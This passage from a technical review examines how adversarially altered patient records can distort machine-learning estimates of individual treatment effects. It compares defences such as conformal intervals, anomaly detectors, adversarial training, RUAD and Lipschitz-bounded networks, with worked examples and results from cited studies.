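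This "naive" method tends to give very wide intervals, so Lei and Candès propose a nested one. They split the data and use one part to build intervals for the outcomes. For each treated patient in the other part, they subtract the interval for the missing untreated outcome from the observed outcome, and they do the reverse for untreated patients. This gives an interval for each patient's treatment effect, and they train another model to predict these intervals from the patients' features. The "exact" version adds another conformal step to guarantee coverage, while the "inexact" version omits it to get shorter intervals.

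Lei and Candès tested their approach on 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each, aiming for 95% coverage. To simplify the problem, they set every untreated outcome to zero. The conformal intervals covered the individual effects almost exactly 95% of the time. The usual confidence intervals from causal forests and X-learners had coverage below 95% in every setting, even when judged only on the average effect they were designed to cover.

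Alaa and colleagues apply the conformal step directly to the effect model, measuring its error against the substitute target ỹ that DR-learners and similar methods train on. For a DR-learner, the substitute usually varies more than the true effect does, so the intervals tend to be wide enough to cover the true effect. The table shows their results on the infant data with a 90% coverage target. Interval lengths are in units of the simulated outcome.

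| Method | Effects covered | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and Candès, naive | 98% | 8.9 |
| Lei and Candès, exact | 100% | 10.0 |
| Lei and Candès, inexact | 86% | 5.1 |
| Conformal X-learner | 83% | 4.4 |
| Conformal DR-learner | 97% | 8.0 |
| Conformal transformed outcome | 100% | 29.2 |

The two methods with the shortest intervals missed the coverage target, and the rest covered more effects than required. In *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation*, Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser (2025) also found, across eleven papers, that intervals were often too wide for practical use and that many did not adapt to how hard each individual's effect was to predict.

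A hospital could flag every patient whose interval contains δ. In the simplest conformal method, all intervals have the same width, so this rule flags patients only by how close their estimates are to δ. A patient whose estimate has been pushed far past δ by an edit would therefore go unflagged.

Yes-or-no outcomes make the alarm even less useful. For the unaltered record in the opening example, the chance of recovery is 85% with the drug and 25% without it. If the two outcomes are independent, 64% of such patients recover only with the drug, 32% have the same outcome either way, and 4% recover only without it. A 95% interval for one person's y1 − y0 must therefore run from 0 to 1, even if the model is perfect. That interval contains δ = 0.2, so the patient is flagged even though the average benefit is 60 percentage points. These intervals are meant to contain one patient's effect, which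 is harder than checking whether τ̂(x) is close to the average effect for similar patients.

The coverage figure is an average, so it can hide groups for whom the intervals usually fail. Delbianco and Tohmé simulated patients with 20 features and set a coverage target of 90%. A conformal DR-learner like that of Alaa and colleagues covered 94.5% of effects overall but only 62.3% in the worst-covered tenth of patients, grouped by their features. Lei and Candès's method covered 87.3% overall and 57.9% in the worst group.

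Delbianco and Tohmé's method calibrates each interval mainly on similar patients. It raised coverage in the worst group to 98%. The intervals were of similar length, except for the 4.7% that were infinite. An interval is infinite when either treatment group has too few similar patients. This means roughly fewer than 19 when the coverage target is 90% and the permitted 10% of misses is split equally between the two potential outcomes. An infinite interval could be a useful warning to a doctor that the data contain few people like this patient.

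### What an attack does to an interval

All these guarantees assume that the new record comes from the same population as the calibration records. An adversarial example breaks that assumption, because someone chose it for the error it produces. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), which concerns attacks on computer networks, gives the general formula. If q is the allowed error and F(q) is the share of cases with an error of at most q, then

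coverage under attack = F_attacked(q) < F_clean(q) ≈ 1 − α

where 1 − α is the target coverage. Suppose 90% of clean records have errors of at most 10 points, and an attack adds 6 points to every error. The interval now contains the truth only for records whose original error was 4 points or less. If those made up 45% of the total, coverage has halved, but the intervals are exactly as wide as before and give no sign of trouble.

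Several defences exist for classifiers, which return a set of possible labels instead of an interval. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) attacks the calibration data as well, so that the allowed error is larger. With a 90% target, this can keep coverage between, say, 87% and 93% over a range of attack strengths. Calibrating with a stronger attack shifts that range towards stronger attacks without widening it, so the defender still has to guess roughly how strong the real attack will be.

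A more cautious approach includes every label that the model would have accepted for some version of the input within the perturbation limit. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, one such method had to include all 1,000. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, cut the average to 111 labels by using a network with limited sensitivity to its input. Their sets contained the right label 97.4% of the time, against a target of 90%.

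High coverage alone is weak evidence that a defence is useful. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025), six defences had coverage of about 90% under the same attack, but their average prediction set sizes ranged from 32 to 71 labels.

The cautious approach should carry over to treatment effects. A program could calculate an interval for every record in the region R(x) and report a combined interval from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. If the true record is in the region, the combined interval contains that record's interval, so coverage can't fall below its usual level. However, the combined interval may be wider, and intervals in this field are already too wide. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments on attacked intervals tested this, because they all used classifiers.

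### Unusual records

An anomaly detector ignores the estimated effect and measures how unusual the record is. For a table of numbers, a common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how features vary together. For two features a and b, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation ρ, the squared distance is

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²)

Suppose birth weight and head circumference have a correlation of 0.8. A baby who is one standard deviation above average on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of 1.1. A baby who is one above average in weight and one below in head circumference has a D² of 10, although each measurement alone is as common as the first baby's. If both features follow normal distributions, an alarm set at D² = 6 would flag about 5% of real babies, including the second baby but not the first.

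The detector is much worse at finding small edits. If an edit raises an exactly average baby's weight by 0.3 standard deviations and lowers head circumference by the same amount, D² is only 0.9, and more than half of real babies have a higher value. D² is this low even though opposite changes are more suspicious than changes in the same direction. The detector can catch such an edit only if the original record was already close to the alarm level.

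For images and signals, developers often train a network to compress and rebuild inputs, then flag any input that differs too much from its rebuilt version. This works best when an attack leaves traces that natural inputs lack. Wiedeman and Wang describe earlier work by Han and colleagues, who noticed that standard attacks on ECGs left square-edged waves that no heart would produce. When Han and colleagues smoothed the changes, the altered ECGs looked natural but still fooled the classifier.

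Genuine patients can also be unusual. Someone with a rare disease may trigger the alarm at every visit, and if the hospital responds by ignoring the model, that person loses any benefit it offers. But the estimate may really be unreliable, because the model was trained on few similar patients.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an anomaly detector for health records or medical images against inputs altered to distort an estimated treatment effect. A detector that catches ECGs or images altered to change a diagnosis might still miss these inputs, because distorting an estimated effect may take a smaller alteration.

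### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can search for an edit that avoids it. If D(x′) is the detector's score and c is the level that triggers the alarm, the attacker's problem becomes:

maximise |τ̂(x′) − τ̂(x)| subject to x′ in R(x) and D(x′) ≤ c

Defences have often looked strong until someone designed an attack to get around them. Massena and colleagues note that popular defences failed against more sophisticated attacks, and Wiedeman and Wang say the same of early methods that hid the model's gradient. Good results against attacks that ignore a detector are therefore weak evidence that it would catch attacks designed to evade it.

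A detector can limit the damage even when the attacker knows about it. In the matched-patient example, the detector flags estimates outside 43 to 85 points. The attacker can lower an estimate of 60 to about 44 without being flagged, but with δ at 20 points the patient still gets treated. Dropout variance sets no such limit because it measures only whether the versions of the network agree. If an edit can lower all their estimates together, the detector accepts any estimate.

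A detection method that a skilled attacker could evade may still catch many accidental errors, such as typing mistakes or readings from a badly adjusted machine, because these errors aren't designed to avoid detection.

### Few altered records, many alarms

Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if altered records are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 records have alterations that matter. A detector with 90% sensitivity catches 9 of them. If it also flags 5% of the other 9,990, it produces about 500 false alarms. A doctor would then have to review about 57 flagged records for each altered one found. At ten minutes per record, reviewing all the flagged records would take about 85 hours.

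Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than raising the sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would add just one true alarm. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would leave only 10 false alarms, so almost half of all alarms would be real.

Requiring two detectors to agree before flagging a record can reduce false alarms. Consider a set of 10,000 records, 10 of them altered, where each detector catches 90% of the altered records and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the detectors' mistakes are independent, both would flag about 8 of the altered records and 25 of the others. In practice, both may flag the same unusual patients, which would cause many more false alarms.

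A detector's alarms are more often worth acting on if it looks for all unreliable estimates, not only those caused by altered records. Suppose 500 of 10,000 estimates are bad enough to change a treatment decision, mostly because the model has seen few similar patients. A detector that catches 90% of the bad estimates and wrongly flags 5% of the others would catch 450 and raise 475 false alarms, so nearly half its alarms would be worth acting on. A hospital should therefore judge a detector by how many bad decisions it prevents as well as by how many altered records it finds.

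### What to do with a flag

A flag on an estimate is a reason to check the patient's record, but it does not show whether the estimate is too high or too low. Automatically withholding treatment after a flag would be a mistake, because a patient who needs the drug would be harmed as much by a false flag as by an estimate that wrongly showed no benefit.

A flag is most useful when it shows which feature makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose the estimated benefit is 15 points at a blood pressure of 139 and 27 points at 141, the hospital treats patients whose estimated benefit is above 20 points, and the patient's reading was 141. The doctor should measure blood pressure again, deciding in advance how many readings to average so that nobody can stop at a convenient one. If the average is 150 and the estimates near 150 are all well above 20 points, the doctor can use the model's estimate with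 more confidence.

If the average is 140, more measurements are unlikely to help. The doctor should set the individual estimate aside and use the average effect in trials of similar patients, any clinical guideline, and how the patient feels about the side effects. The doctor should also record the flag and the final decision. If many flags come from one clinic, or begin when a new blood analyser arrives, the people who maintain the model should look for a common cause.

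## Making the estimated effect harder to move

A flag leaves the doctor without an estimate to rely on, so it would be better if small changes to a record moved the estimate less. Developers can train a model on altered records, which should make its estimates steadier. They can also build a model with a known limit on how fast its estimates can change, which guarantees that a change of a given size can't move the estimate beyond a set amount.

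### Training on altered patients

Adversarial training repeats the search for damaging records throughout training. For each batch of patients, the program:

1. searches for the altered version of each record, within the perturbation limit θ, that gives the current network the largest loss;
2. calculates the loss on the original and altered records, using the original patient's outcome for both;
3. adjusts the network's weights to reduce both losses;
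4. starts again with the next batch, because the adjusted network has different weak points.

If both records count equally, training minimises the average over patients of

½ × loss(x) + ½ × max loss(x′), for x′ in R(x)

Papangelou and colleagues tried this on their simulated trials. They made some altered patients by searching on the observed outcome and others by searching on the effect, taking the missing outcome from a nearest neighbour. As in the subgroup experiment, they held the two most predictive of the 15 features fixed. Retraining with equal weight on original and altered patients lowered PEHE and made the network better at identifying the subgroup that benefits.

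Both results are encouraging, but they measure accuracy, not how far a new search could still move the retrained network's estimates. Random changes to the same 13 features might also have helped, so we can't tell whether training needed the worst changes.

Adversarial training can't give a guarantee either. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with guaranteed stability, that the search used in training only approximates the worst record. Training therefore lowers a loss that underestimates the worst case, and a better search may find errors that the first one missed.

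The 2018 method also requires someone to know which features are predictive. Papangelou and colleagues suggest asking medical experts or using an algorithm, but an algorithm may confuse prognostic and predictive features, as treatment-effect models do. If the analyst mistakenly holds a prognostic feature fixed, the network stays sensitive to it. Letting the search change a predictive feature is worse, because training then makes the network ignore a real difference in benefit.

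In the simulated trial, the true effect drops from 0.46 to 0 at the subgroup's border. If altered patients from outside the subgroup were as common inside the border as real members, the network would fit the data best by estimating an effect of 0.23 there, half the true benefit. A cautious analyst could alter only clearly prognostic features. Trial designers often know some of these because they use them to balance the groups when randomising.

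A purely prognostic feature should still affect the predicted outcomes, but training on altered records with unchanged outcomes pushes the network to ignore it. This does little harm when θ is small. In the simulation, raising the prognostic feature X7 by 0.3 standard deviations lowers an average untreated patient's chance of a good outcome from 27% to 24%. Raising it by a full standard deviation lowers the chance to 18%. A network that ignored a difference that large would predict outcomes badly, even if the errors cancelled in the estimated effect.

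### RUAD, a method from marketing

Sun and colleagues designed RUAD (robustness-enhanced uplift modeling with adversarial feature desensitization) for marketing. It requires neither the missing outcome nor prior knowledge of which features are predictive.

RUAD first selects a fixed share of the features and sets the rest to zero. The selector learns which features to keep by how well they predict the observed response and the transformed outcome, the substitute for the effect that some direct methods use. RUAD's search for the largest change in the estimated effect then starts from this reduced record, x_m. With a squared loss, it maximises

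(τ̂(x′) − τ̂(x_m))²

The published version starts at x′ = x_m, where the gradient of this loss is zero, so a working version must first change x′ by a small random amount.

RUAD then picks a random point between x_m and the record that the search found. This keeps the changes moderate, since large ones could disrupt feature selection early in training. It then penalises the squared difference between the estimates at that point and at x_m. If the estimate is 0.60 at x_m and 0.30 at the random point, the penalty is β × (0.60 − 0.30)² = 0.09β, where β sets the importance of stability relative to accuracy.

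RUAD alters the features that its selector found most useful. This is nearly the opposite of the 2018 method, in which Papangelou and colleagues froze the features that mattered most to the effect. Some of the features RUAD alters are probably predictive, so the penalty can suppress real differences in benefit. The prediction losses counteract this to an extent that depends on β.

Sun and colleagues tested RUAD on the 747-child infant health data and on "production" data from the short-video platform. They used two scores to measure how well a model ranks people by benefit. The Qini coefficient measures how much more benefit comes from treating people in the model's order than in random order. For the rank correlation, they divided people into groups by estimated effect and checked whether the groups' observed effects followed the same order.

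| Data | Groups | Score | RUAD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant health | 5 | Qini | 0.9021 | 0.8374 (DragonNet) |
| Infant health | 5 | Rank correlation | 0.8184 | 0.8204 (causal forest) |
| Infant health | 10 | Qini | 0.9127 | 0.8305 (DragonNet) |
| Infant health | 10 | Rank correlation | 0.8248 | 0.8575 (DragonNet) |
| Production | 5 | Qini | 2.4433 | 2.1798 (transformed outcome) |
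| Production | 5 | Rank correlation | 0.6877 | 0.7666 (transformed outcome) |
| Production | 10 | Qini | 2.3733 | 2.2030 (transformed outcome) |
| Production | 10 | Rank correlation | 0.7288 | 0.6899 (causal forest) |

RUAD had the best Qini coefficient in all four comparisons but the best rank correlation in only one. This may be partly because Sun and colleagues chose the models' settings by Qini coefficient. With five groups, RUAD's Qini lead on the infant data is 0.065, less than the reported spread in either method's scores (0.097 for RUAD and 0.072 for DragonNet), so it could be due to chance. Its lead is much larger than the spread on the production data, where removing the adversarial step lowered the five-group Qini coefficient from 2.44 to 2.11, and removing feature selection lowered it only to 2.32.

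Both scores depend only on the order of the estimates, which isn't enough for a hospital with a fixed treatment threshold. If the penalty halved every estimate, the scores would stay the same, but a patient whose estimate fell from 0.36 to 0.18 would no longer be treated at a threshold of 0.2.

Sun and colleagues also repeated their earlier noise test with RUAD in place of the ordinary S-learner, and the estimated effects across the five groups changed less. But they again retrained the model on each noisy copy of the data rather than attacking a model that was already trained.

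No later study appears to have tested either RUAD or the 2018 training method independently. The closest is *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases* (2026), which examines how measurement error, selection bias, hidden confounding and spillover between customers affect marketing models. It focuses on these ordinary data flaws rather than on deliberately chosen changes. RUAD's results may also not hold on other datasets. In *Benchmarking for Deep Uplift Modeling in Online Marketing* (2024), most models performed differently on two marketing datasets, and one that did very well on the first was particularly weak on the second.

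### A limit on how far an estimate can move

A guarantee has to cover every record within the perturbation limit, including those that no search has tried. Developers can give one if they know a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the estimated effect never changes by more than L per unit of change in the record:

|τ̂(x′) − τ̂(x)| ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖

A change of size θ therefore moves the estimate by at most Lθ. Suppose L = 0.5, θ = 0.1 and the treatment threshold δ is 0.2, so the estimate can move by at most 0.05. An estimate of 0.27 can't fall below 0.22, so the patient will still get the treatment. An estimate of 0.23 has no such guarantee, because the limit allows it to fall to 0.18. It might still stay above the threshold, since L describes the steepest part of the model, which could be flatter near this patient.

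At these settings, estimates between 0.15 and 0.25 have no guarantee. If the estimates are spread evenly from −0.10 to 0.50, one patient in six falls in that range.

The guarantee also applies to a record that someone may already have altered. If the received record has an estimate of 0.27 and the true record is within 0.1 of it, the true record's estimate is at least 0.22. Once L is known, checking this takes one run of the model, whereas a local scan takes many and may miss the worst record.

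L and θ must use the same measure of distance. Guarantees often use Euclidean distance, whereas the 2018 searches limited the change to each feature separately. If each of 25 features can change by 0.1, the altered record can be 0.1 × √25 = 0.5 away in Euclidean distance, and the estimate can move by up to 0.25. Even if only three features can change, the estimate can move by up to 0.087, which is too much to guarantee that the model will still recommend treatment for the patient with an estimated effect of 0.27.

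Some models have no finite L. A causal forest's estimate can jump when a record changes only slightly, and Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite L that holds for all inputs. This affects the pretrained models described earlier, although a transformer can still have a finite L within a bounded range of records.

Randomised smoothing can provide a limit for any model, including a forest. It adds random noise to the record many times and averages the estimates. Because a difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s gives the average an L of at most √(2/π)/s, or about 0.8/s. If the noise is half a standard deviation of each feature, L is at most 1.6, so a change of 0.1 moves the average by at most 0.16. The program can run only a finite number of noisy copies,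 so the guarantee is probabilistic. The noise also blurs real differences between patients.

### Why adding the two branches' limits is loose

If a one-unit change in the input can move the prediction with treatment by at most L₁ and the one without by at most L₀, then it can move the estimated effect by at most L₁ + L₀. The effect moves that much only when both predictions move as far as they can in opposite directions. If raising a feature by one unit instead raises the prediction with treatment by 0.5 and the one without by 0.4, the estimated effect rises by only 0.1, while the sum of the two limits is 0.9.

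Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, use a similar example to show how much cancellation a proof can take into account. They consider the difference σ(μx) − σ(λx), where σ is an activation function, the curve that each unit of a network applies to its input. With μ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the limits are:

| What the proof assumes about the slope of σ | Limit on the difference |
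|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.1 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.9 |

ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a slope between 0 and 1. A proof that uses this fact and considers both branches together can lower the limit from 0.9 to 0.5.

Methods for classifiers can help because a classifier's safety margin is the difference between two scores, just as an estimated effect is the difference between two predictions. If the two outputs, taken as a pair, move a Euclidean distance of at most L per unit of change in the input, their difference moves by at most √2 × L. Applying L to each output separately and adding would give a looser limit of 2L.

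### How tight the limits are in practice

The simplest way to find an upper limit on L is to multiply the most that each layer of the network can stretch a change. This assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can, which may never happen. Kuang and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the product was 100 to more than 10²⁰ times too high. If the true L is 0.5, a limit 100 times too high is 50. That limit would allow a change of 0.1 to move the estimate by 5, although an estimate between −1 and 1 cannot move by more than 2.

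*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes a trade-off between computing time and precision when estimating a network's Lipschitz constant. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for all large networks. Sampling gradients is faster and often gives a close estimate, but it can miss the steepest point, so it doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

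Kuang and colleagues compared three upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a change in input can change the output, for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Multiplying the bounds for each layer gave 26.78. Rescaling the layers without changing the network's output lowered this to 21.94 in 31 seconds, and a more complex method reached 17.88 in nearly five minutes. The true constant could be lower than 17.88.

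Asiaee and Pal (2026), in *Improving RCT-Based Treatment Effect Estimation Under Covariate Mismatch via Calibrated Alignment*, calculated limits for a treatment-effect network that combines trial data with a larger observational dataset. The limits were between 0.55 and 0.95 for the parts that predict outcomes from the transformed features. The limits for the part that transforms the features were too high to be useful, partly because of how the calculation handles a normalisation step. The network therefore has no useful guarantee for a change to the patient's record. Asiaee and Pal present their figures as diagnostics, not as a certification of the whole network.

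Training can make the limits tighter. Kuang and colleagues penalised the product of the layers' limits during training and used a new activation function. Their networks fitted the digit data better than the five alternatives at seven of ten limits, and every method was between 98.05% and 98.79% accurate on new digits. It isn't clear that constrained treatment-effect models would do as well, because differences in benefit between patients are usually much harder to learn than differences between digits.

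A hospital may need a limit only for the region around its patient's record, not one that holds for every possible record. Kuang and colleagues note that efficient methods can calculate this limit very accurately when the region is small enough.

Software errors can also invalidate a guarantee. One common method estimates a layer's limit in steps that rise toward the true value, so stopping early makes L too low. If the program computed L as 0.5 when the true value was 0.8, the estimate of 0.27 could fall to 0.19 despite its guarantee. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable errors in a published certification program.

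### Losing real differences between patients

Limiting how fast the estimate can change also limits how closely it can follow the true effect. At the subgroup border in the 2018 simulation, the estimate from a model with L = 0.5 takes at least 0.92 standard deviations to fall from 0.46 to 0. If this slope is centred on the border, the model underestimates the benefit for subgroup members within 0.46 standard deviations of the border and overestimates it for non-members equally close. For each of the two features that define the subgroup, about 31% of patients have a value in this range.

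The harm depends on the treatment threshold δ. With δ = 0.2, the model makes the wrong decision only for outsiders within 0.06 standard deviations of the border. With δ = 0.4, members within 0.34 standard deviations of the border do not get a treatment they should get.

A more flexible design can't avoid this drawback, because it comes from L itself. *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, 2026) proves that ordinary ReLU networks with a limit on each layer can approximate any function with an overall limit of 1 as closely as desired within a bounded region. Researchers had suspected that limiting each layer ruled out some of these functions. The proof covers networks with several outputs, such as the two predicted outcomes, but does not show that training will find a good approximation.

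Shalit and colleagues also assume, in part of their theory, that potential outcomes change smoothly with a patient's features. This assumption supports some finite limit but doesn't determine how low it should be. If L is lower than the true effect requires, more data won't remove the resulting error.

Adversarial balancing, which trains a network to hide which treatment patients received, has a related danger. *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026) argues that it can erase clinically important differences between patients. For example, a model for sepsis may no longer distinguish patients who need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, from those who don't. *CAETC* (2026) cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which adversarial balancing lost a significant amount of information about patients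 and made outcome predictions worse. These results show that forcing a model to ignore differences can be harmful, but they don't measure how much harm limiting L would do, because that is a different constraint.

Using a different limit for each feature could reduce the loss. If L_j is the limit for feature j, then

|τ̂(x′) − τ̂(x)| ≤ Σ L_j × |x′_j − x_j|

A developer could set a low limit for a prognostic feature that is hard to measure and a high one for a predictive feature that is easy to measure. With a limit of 0.1 for blood pressure, a measurement error of 0.4 standard deviations would move the estimate by at most 0.04. With a limit of 1 for a gene test, the model could still separate patients who benefit from those who don't. But the developer would again need to know which features are predictive.

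### Stable estimates can still be wrong

Like a local scan, a guarantee misses errors that shift all nearby estimates together, such as those from confounding or poisoned training data. In the heart-transplant example, where nobody recorded who smoked, the model might estimate a benefit of 0.27 for a patient whose true benefit is 0.10. With L = 0.5, θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the guarantee holds, so the model wrongly recommends the operation for every nearby version of the record. Brau and colleagues likewise point out that a guarantee for a classifier shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

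Guarantees can also become less useful when a model is used on new kinds of patients. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar loss in image classifiers that used randomised smoothing. On ordinary handwritten digits, accuracy was 72% and the average guaranteed radius, the size of change that could not alter a correct prediction, was 0.37. In another test, colour was a clue to the right answer in the training images, but the researchers reversed that relationship in the test images. Accuracy fell to 21% and the average radius to 0.07. A treatment-effect model could have the same problem if it learned from one hospital's prescribing habits and was then used at another where doctors selected patients for treatment differently.
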